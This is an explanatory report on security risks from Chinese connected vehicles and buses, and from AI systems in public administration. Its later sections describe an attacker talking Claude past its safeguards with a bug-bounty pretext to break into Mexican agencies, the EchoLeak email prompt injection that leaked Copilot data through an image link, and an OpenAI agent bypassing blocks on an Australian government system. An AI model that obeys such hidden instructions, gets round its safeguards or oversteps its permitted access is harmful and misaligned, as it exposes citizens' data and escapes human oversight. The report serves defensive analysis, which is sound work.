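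How much a ban helps depends on how secure the remaining products are. Suppose a hostile state tries to disable a fleet during a crisis. Let b be the chance that it can break in from outside, and k the chance that it can make the manufacturer help. If the manufacturer is beyond the state's reach, the attempt succeeds with probability b. If the manufacturer is within reach, and the two routes are independent, the probability is

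1 − (1 − b)(1 − k)

With b = 5 per cent and k = 80 per cent, the state succeeds 5 per cent of the time against the first fleet and 81 per cent against the second. If both fleets are badly secured, so that b is 60 per cent, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time against the first and 92 per cent against the second. These numbers are illustrative, but a country gains much less from banning foreign cars if it neglects the security of its own.

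### What the US rule covers

BIS issued its rule on 14 January 2025. It applies to new vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). It covers the vehicle connectivity system, which is the hardware and software that lets a car communicate with the outside world, including the telematics unit. It also covers the software of an automated driving system (ADS).

| What the rule prohibits | Starting with |
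|---|---|
| Sale of connected vehicles by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build them in the US | Model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of vehicles with connectivity or ADS software from companies linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Import of connectivity hardware from such companies | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control also can't offer commercial services using cars with an automated driving system, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. This would rule out a Chinese robotaxi service.

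To show compliance, importers and manufacturers send BIS a yearly declaration with basic information about their business and suppliers. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent reports that BIS dropped a requirement to attach a list of software components. Companies can ask BIS whether a transaction is allowed, or apply for permission to do something the rule forbids. BIS has also issued three general exemptions, which, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cover cars imported for purposes such as testing or repair, goods that will be re-exported, and products on a register of approved suppliers that BIS has yet to publish.

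The rule exempts software components that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under a foreign adversary's control alters them after that date. This fits the argument about updates, because the supplier can't add a malicious function later, although one that was already hidden would remain. It also exempts most open-source software, as well as firmware (software that controls a particular piece of hardware), so a Chinese modem with Chinese firmware could apparently still go into a model-year 2029 car.

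Cameras, radar and lidar don't count as connectivity systems. Excluding them makes sense for preventing spying, since a lidar can't send data out of the car unless something else transmits it. It makes less sense for preventing sabotage, because a supplier could in principle build a lidar that stops reporting pedestrians when it receives a certain pattern of light, which would work without an internet connection.

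City buses are too heavy to fall under the US rule banning Chinese and Russian connected vehicles. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left commercial vehicles for separate rules, Fortnam (2025) reported in *BIS makes flurry of changes to Chinese, Russian connected vehicle ban*.

### What Congress may add

The SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a safety case for automated vehicles, has a section on connected vehicles but would not ban anything new. The version in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to review how the BIS rule is working and another 60 days to brief four congressional committees. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

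The Connected Vehicle Security Act would go much further. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that on 2 December 2026 the bill's sponsors announced that House and Senate leaders had agreed to block the import, manufacture and sale of Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. The House was due to vote the following week, and the bill needed a two-thirds majority. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) reports that the latest House text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Like the BIS rule, the bill would cover vehicles and software from 2027 and hardware from 2030. BIS can withdraw its own rule, but only Congress could repeal the law.

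The bill would also restrict who may own a carmaker. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) notes that the proposed ownership thresholds could affect companies based outside China. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, said in July that it needed substantial changes. A Chinese shareholder with a small stake and no say in the software is a much smaller security concern than a Chinese company that signs the car's software updates.

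### Two buses in a mine

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, carried out the best-known public test of the argument. It tested two electric buses in a mine, where rock blocked outside signals, to find out whether someone could stop them remotely or use their cameras for surveillance. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

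Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply on its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates at all. Indstøy and Tjomsland's presentation of the test, *Lion Cage*, concluded that a "kill switch" was possible on the Yutong bus but not on the VDL.

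They found that neither bus could be part of a camera surveillance network, because the exterior cameras had no outside connection. Ruter said more broadly that the buses' cameras are not connected to the internet. But according to the presentation, the interior cameras on both buses were online and connected to a partner company in Sweden.

Ruter did not report that anyone had shut down a bus remotely or that Yutong had misused its access. Ruter also told the Associated Press (2025) that nobody can operate the buses remotely, so the danger is that someone could disable a bus rather than steer it.

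Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that its telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Ruter and Yutong agree about the steering but not about the power supply, and losing power would stop a bus even if its steering were protected. Ruter's finding deserves more weight than Yutong's assurance because it came from an examination of the bus, but a demonstrated shutdown would have been stronger evidence.

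The test also can't show that Chinese buses are less secure than European ones, because it compared a new Chinese bus that receives remote updates with an older European one that doesn't. Sustainable Bus points out that the new Mercedes eIntouro has remote updates too. A fairer comparison would have used a bus like that.

For now, Ruter can protect its Yutong buses fairly easily. According to Bus-News, all their outside communication goes through one connection, which can be cut by removing the SIM card. Ruter is also developing firewalls and a way to hold back updates for inspection, though this would also delay urgent security fixes. Isolating buses will become harder as they become more automated. A self-driving bus has to connect its cameras to its steering and brakes, and Indstøy and Tjomsland expect that such systems will be impossible to isolate.

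### Limits on buyers in Europe and China

Norway has proposed limits on Chinese buses but no ban. A consultation paper from the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet), *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (August 2026), proposed advising counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security. It would also advise them to avoid depending on a few manufacturers or a single country. If counties can't find enough suitable electric buses, a new exemption would let them buy other kinds, including diesel. The consultation closed on 19 November.

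The ministry's main concern is concentration. Norway's road authority estimates that, without new measures, about 60 per cent of the country's buses will come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033. If each manufacturer had a 5 per cent chance of being unable to keep its buses running in a crisis, a country that bought from only one would have a 5 per cent chance of losing its whole fleet. With four manufacturers that each supplied a quarter of the fleet and failed independently, the chance of losing at least half the fleet would fall to 1.4 per cent, though the chance of losing some buses would rise to 19 per cent. Manufacturers in the same country aren't independent, because one government could give orders to all of them.

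Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) notes that a supplier could also stop buses by withholding parts or service. This requires no cyberattack, and a firewall cannot prevent it.

Britain has kept its Chinese buses and relies for security on how they are updated. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told a parliamentary committee in May that Yutong made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses and that these get their updates in workshops, not remotely. This makes it much harder to disable all 600 at a chosen moment. A workshop could still unknowingly install a hidden function, such as one that acts on a certain date, but the effect would be limited because the 600 buses are only 2 per cent of the total.

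The European Commission has said it will explore ways to encourage companies in high-risk sectors to use at least two suppliers. This would reduce dependence on a dominant supplier without excluding any country's suppliers.

China has similar worries about American cars. In 2021, its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of concerns about their cameras.

### Ability and intent

Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch direct cyberattacks on Chinese vehicle brands. Yutong has a commercial reason to avoid such an attack. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that the company earned 21.1 billion yuan from buses abroad in 2025, compared with 15.4 billion at home. If it disabled one customer's buses, it could lose many of its other customers.

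That reason is strongest in peacetime. In a war or a serious crisis, a government might care more about stopping a country's transport than about a bus company's exports. Norway would also need its buses most then, to evacuate civilians and move soldiers. Indstøy and Tjomsland point out that a government could use the threat of stopping the buses as leverage, so it might not have to disable anything.

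### Is a domestic product with the same update system safer?

A domestically made vehicle is safer from interference ordered by a foreign government, but not necessarily from intruders. The Jeep that researchers took over in 2015 was American, and the 800,000 electric cars whose data was exposed on the internet came from European brands. The Norwegian ministry acknowledges that the weaknesses it describes can affect all modern buses. Advisers involved in the mine test took the same view, according to the Danish transport company Movia.

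Chinese products can have both problems. Before the bus test, Indstøy and Tjomsland's team collected data from Indstøy's own car, a Chinese NIO ES8, for two and a half years. About 90 per cent of its data packets went to China. Strong encryption hid the contents of about 70 per cent of the packets, so the destination alone doesn't prove spying. The team also concluded that the car could be used for sabotage "by anyone", because its cybersecurity was below standard. Experts in the bus project found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider has since fixed them. Either a ban or a strict security test for cars from every country would keep such products out.

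Security tests give less protection against the manufacturer itself, which can send a malicious software update after a product passes. The country of origin therefore still matters when products are otherwise equally secure. Norway's National Security Authority judges that the opportunity for harm is greatest when almost the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country outside Norway's security partnerships. By this reasoning, a Chinese company that controls a bus's software updates is a much greater concern than a Chinese-made window motor in a German bus.

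### Protection from cheaper rivals

Some supporters of a ban also gain from it commercially. CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S* (2026) reports that a group of American carmakers warned of data going to Beijing. *U.S. Automakers Still Pushing For Complete Ban Of Chinese Cars* (Rivers, 2026) divides the industry's case into fear of surveillance and reluctance to compete with a cheaper product. The sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act are open about its economic aim, and the headline of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) includes a promise to strengthen the American car industry.

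Europe also mixes security with support for its own industry. A new EU regulation lets transport companies favour electric buses based on their origin, but Region Hovedstaden, Copenhagen's regional authority, describes the regulation's purpose as promoting the European bus industry.

A trade motive doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether a ban is broader than security requires. Norway is a useful comparison because it has no large car industry to protect. Norway would accept some diesel buses under its proposal, despite its ambitious climate targets, which suggests the security concern is genuine. The proposal is also much narrower than the American bill.

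These restrictions raise costs for buyers. Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. In September 2026, Movia published a review by the consulting firm EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. EY used questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so its review can't rule out a hidden function. The review also can't show what the Chinese government might order in a crisis.

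### Waiting for proof

Governments reply that proof of sabotage would come too late. Norway's Ministry of Transport (Samferdselsdepartementet) wants to reduce dependence on these suppliers whatever its technical studies find. Buses stay in service for years after a county buys them, flaws in their software are hard to find, and a supplier can hide a backdoor for later use. If the sabotage is discovered only when 60 per cent of the country's buses won't start, nobody can replace them that week.

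This is a good argument for acting without proof, but it doesn't justify every measure whatever its price. If a shutdown of Movia's Chinese buses would cost 2 billion kroner, paying 26 million a year to change supplier is worthwhile only when it lowers the yearly chance of a shutdown by at least 1.3 percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance, but a buyer can compare the price with that of cheaper protection, such as a firewall or installing updates in the workshop. The case for a restriction is strongest where many vehicles depend on one supplier and the country would need them in a crisis.

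Restrictions on new purchases also do nothing about vehicles already in use. The US rule does not apply to them. Norway had 660 Chinese electric buses by June 2025, with another 1,200 on the way. Operators of those buses will need firewalls, control over updates and a stock of spare parts, whatever the government decides about future purchases.

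## Why does AI in public administration raise national security concerns?

A government that connects an AI system to its files and services also gives intruders a single place from which to read the files and disrupt the services. An intruder working for a foreign state can use this access to spy or, where the system is connected to water or traffic control, to endanger the public. Attackers have already used AI to break into government networks. In the best-documented case, they stole a very large amount of data but failed to reach the controls of a water system.

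### What changes when a city adopts AI

US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants spent three months trying Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts text and searches a user's emails and documents.

Suppose a city gives its staff a similar assistant. The tax office, the housing department and the waterworks used to keep their records in separate systems with separate passwords. The assistant is useful because it can search all of them. An intruder who takes over an account with broad access could use it to ask for the home addresses of everyone who works at a nearby air base. Foreign intelligence services want such data. In 2015, the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

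National agencies hold even more personal data in one place. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that one Australian agency, which runs public health insurance, welfare payments and child support, handles personal information on more than 27 million people. Auditors found that its privacy arrangements were inadequate for the risk.

Few cities can build their own model, so most will rent one from a handful of companies. A breach at one supplier could then affect hundreds of cities at once, the same concentration risk that has raised concern in Norway about its buses.

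The risk grows when the assistant becomes an agent that can issue permits or change payments as well as find files. A benefits office has to read what the public sends, whereas a factory can block messages from strangers, so a hidden instruction to the model can arrive in an ordinary application. That instruction might cause a read-only assistant to reveal someone's file, or an agent to approve a false claim.

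Some city systems also control physical equipment. In 2014, Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan took control of a network of nearly 100 traffic signals, with the road agency's permission. They could change the lights, but a separate device at each junction prevented green in conflicting directions. If each junction still had such a device, an attacker who controlled a city's traffic AI could not create conflicting greens either, but could still block the roads to a hospital.

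### What the European figures count

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ranks public administration as the most targeted sector in the EU. The sector accounted for 38.2 per cent of all incidents recorded from July 2024 to June 2025, according to *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis (2025)). In the next edition, which covers all of 2025, its share was 32 per cent, still the highest of any sector (ENISA (2026)).

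Bakatsis studied 586 publicly reported incidents from 2024, 69 per cent of which targeted central government. Most of the incidents briefly disrupted websites. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack disrupts a website by using many computers to send it so many requests that ordinary visitors can't use it.

| Kind of incident in 2024 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS attack | 64% | 375 |
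| Data breach | 17.4% | 102 |
| Ransomware | 10% | 59 |
| Other | 9% | 50 |

The DDoS attacks were usually short and rarely had a significant effect. A pro-Russian group called NoName057(16) claimed 46 per cent of them, often after political events such as a decision to support Ukraine. In 2025, DDoS attacks made up 82 per cent of the events in public administration. The sector's other events made up about 6 per cent (0.32 × 0.18) of all the incidents ENISA recorded that year. Manufacturing accounted for 7 per cent, including DDoS attacks.

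In the study, local bodies suffered 24 per cent of the incidents, but 58 per cent of their incidents were intrusions, compared with 33.6 per cent across the whole sector. Local bodies therefore suffered about 41 per cent of all intrusions (0.24 × 0.58 / 0.336), and they usually have less money for security than ministries do.

ENISA classifies incidents by type and suspected attacker but does not count how many involved an AI system, so none of these figures measures attacks on AI. It also relies on public reports, so it misses break-ins that a ministry keeps secret or never discovers, which matters most for espionage. In one place the study links 2.5 per cent of incidents (about 15) to states, and in another 1.2 per cent (about 7).

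CERT-EU, which has access to its clients' networks, reports a higher share of espionage than ENISA. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) classifies 38 per cent of the malicious activity it recorded around the EU's institutions as espionage or prepositioning, which means breaking into systems now to use that access later. CERT-EU deliberately looks harder for espionage, so its share is probably too high for public administration as a whole, while ENISA's is probably too low. CERT-EU dealt with nine significant incidents in 2025, two of which began with attacks on industrial control systems.

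### How an attacker used chatbots against Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person or a small group used commercial AI models to break into Mexican public bodies. The Israeli company Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with the models on the open internet, which helped it reconstruct the campaign.

According to Claims Journal (2026), the attacker told Anthropic's Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for finding and reporting flaws. Claude resisted when the attacker added instructions to delete logs, which an honest tester would have no reason to do. The attacker then stopped discussing it and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

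Gambit says the attacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, for example to find out which passwords a system needed. OpenAI says its models refused the requests it identified as violations of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both banned the accounts.

The attacker exploited at least 20 flaws and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents linked to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* puts the number of agencies at nine and also reports the theft of 15.5 million vehicle records with names, number plates and addresses.

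Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to attract attention. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no break-in, and the state of Jalisco denied that its own systems were affected. But Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and Dragos, which also analysed Triton, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility.

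Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how that intrusion moved towards the physical equipment. The attacker was already in the utility's office network and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the offices and the control systems, and identified it as a valuable target without being told to look for one. The server's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others based on the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

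Claude had also written the attacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program. The methods were familiar, but the attacker apparently knew little about industrial equipment, and Claude supplied that knowledge within hours. A stronger password can stop this kind of attacker, however good their AI is. Dragos advises utilities to monitor their control networks as well, because some attackers will get past the password.

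After the failure in Monterrey, other attackers ran a campaign from April to June 2026 whose targets included Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers struggled to copy files and seem to have relied on AI to fix their scripts. They also left their AI interface open to the internet, which helped Unit 42 track them.

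Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was behind the first Mexican campaign, but US officials suspect one in several recent American cases. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the hackers entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. They also compromised the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police consult about wanted people and stolen cars. Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026) reports that it is unclear how serious the breaches were and that the Chinese embassy rejects the allegations. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry has confirmed that overseas hackers used AI agents against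 its government agencies in July.

### An email that could empty an assistant

In all these cases, the attackers used AI against ordinary computers. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed how someone could attack a government through its own AI. The company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, a month after the British trial ended, and named it EchoLeak.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email. It contained instructions for the model worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not detect them. Because the email covered many subjects, Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked about one of them. Copilot then had both the attacker's instructions and the employee's internal documents in its context.

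The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the researchers found a link format that it did not remove. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent out the address with the sensitive information in it. The browser would have blocked a request to an unapproved site, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

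Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said it had not affected any customers. It fixed the problem on its own servers by May, so no ministry had to install anything. Dependence on one supplier exposed every customer to the same flaw, but it also let Microsoft protect them all at once. The attack could reach only what the employee could read, so a ministry can limit the damage from the next flaw by giving staff access only to the files they need.

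### An agent that went too far

An AI system can also enter government computers without being told to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching health spending for an internal evaluation. It got around blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics system, opened non-public files and wrote files of its own, according to CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's defence minister called the impact "relatively minor".

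OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. The message took another five days to reach the responsible minister. If a hostile state had been behind the intrusion, it would have had about three months before anyone in Canberra knew. The subsequent *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, covers AI companies' duties to report such incidents and how agencies share information about them.

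### What public bodies have to do

In the EU, the main security law for public bodies is the NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024. It covers central government and regional bodies whose failure could seriously disrupt society or the economy. Each country decides whether to include local governments, so although intruders often breach them, they may have no duties under the directive as public administrations. The directive can cover hospitals and water suppliers separately.

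A public body covered by NIS2 must assess its risks, control access, keep backups, train staff and check the security of its suppliers, which would include the company behind an AI assistant. Its managers must approve and oversee these measures. After learning of a significant incident, the body must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

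These deadlines might not have helped in the Australian case. They start only when the public body learns of the incident, and an intrusion that exposes only statistics and file names might not count as significant. Penalties are also weaker for public bodies than for companies, because each country may decide whether to fine public bodies. ENISA's *Public administration increasingly targeted by DDoS attacks* places the sector in a "risk zone", partly because the sector is still at an early stage of meeting the directive's requirements.

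The White House budget office issued two memoranda on federal AI in April 2025. Under the first, an agency must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. This category includes AI that controls safety-critical parts of infrastructure. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Under the second, which covers purchases, agencies are to avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier, and to forbid suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent.

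Britain relies more on guidance. Its voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, covers threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools they use, with exceptions for national security. The Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, also lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds, which is a narrower power than banning all products from a country.

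### The AI Act's deadline and its exemption

The AI Act treats several public uses of AI as high-risk, including decisions on welfare benefits and safety components in road traffic and water supply. The duties for these stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027. The Act's grace period also covers systems already in use by then, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

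Suppose that in November 2027 a city installs a model that sets water pressure. The city can run it for two years and nine months before the Act requires protection against attacks. A private water company with the same model may never have to comply if nobody changes the design. The deadline is therefore stricter for public bodies, although burst pipes are a danger in both cases.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. A camera system that an intelligence service uses only to track foreign spies is exempt, but the Act applies if the police also use it to look for burglars. The Digital Omnibus, as republished by the Future of Life Institute, leaves this exemption unchanged.

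EU countries wanted the exemption because national security is their own responsibility under the EU treaties. Requiring an intelligence agency to publish how its software works would also make little sense. But the exempt systems are the ones that foreign states most want to attack, and the Act doesn't require their makers to protect them against such attacks. Intelligence services may well set their own stricter standards, though outsiders usually can't check. NIS2 similarly excludes bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement, and the two US memoranda exclude national security systems.

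### Is national security the right approach?

The best argument for treating AI in public administration as a national security matter is that intelligence agencies can sometimes detect threats that public bodies can't easily detect themselves, such as a foreign intelligence service having a town hall's passwords. Agencies also learn from their allies. Ciccone (2026), in *Senate Two-minute Statement*, describes a joint warning in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk.

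Treating the security of government AI as a national security matter can also bring more money and authority. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that a third of the government's cybersecurity posts had been vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. A finance ministry may be more willing to fund such posts when the threat is a foreign state. In an emergency, a national authority could also order every ministry to disconnect a compromised AI assistant, an order that one ministry cannot give another.

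The main drawback is secrecy. Outsiders uncovered several of the problems described above. Gambit found the Mexican campaign, Aim Security found the flaw in Copilot, and the research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in another Australian health website. If governments classify more of their AI, fewer outsiders will be able to examine it, but foreign intelligence services will still look for flaws in it.

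Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Even without a national security label, public bodies can be slow to admit failures. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them. A wider exemption would also affect people who have nothing to do with spying. Someone who loses a benefit because of a manipulated model needs to know that a model was involved to challenge the decision.

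Governments can have most of the advantages without most of these drawbacks. Intelligence agencies can warn a benefits office and help it remove an intruder while the office's AI stays under the ordinary rules. For systems that must be secret, a government can appoint an independent inspector with access to classified material. Britain already has one for surveillance, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge.

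It is also reasonable to keep a flaw secret while attackers could still use it, but the secrecy should have a time limit. Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft, waited until it was fixed, and published the details in June 2025, about five months after the report. A ministry could do the same, with a fixed date by which it must tell the people whose data was exposed.
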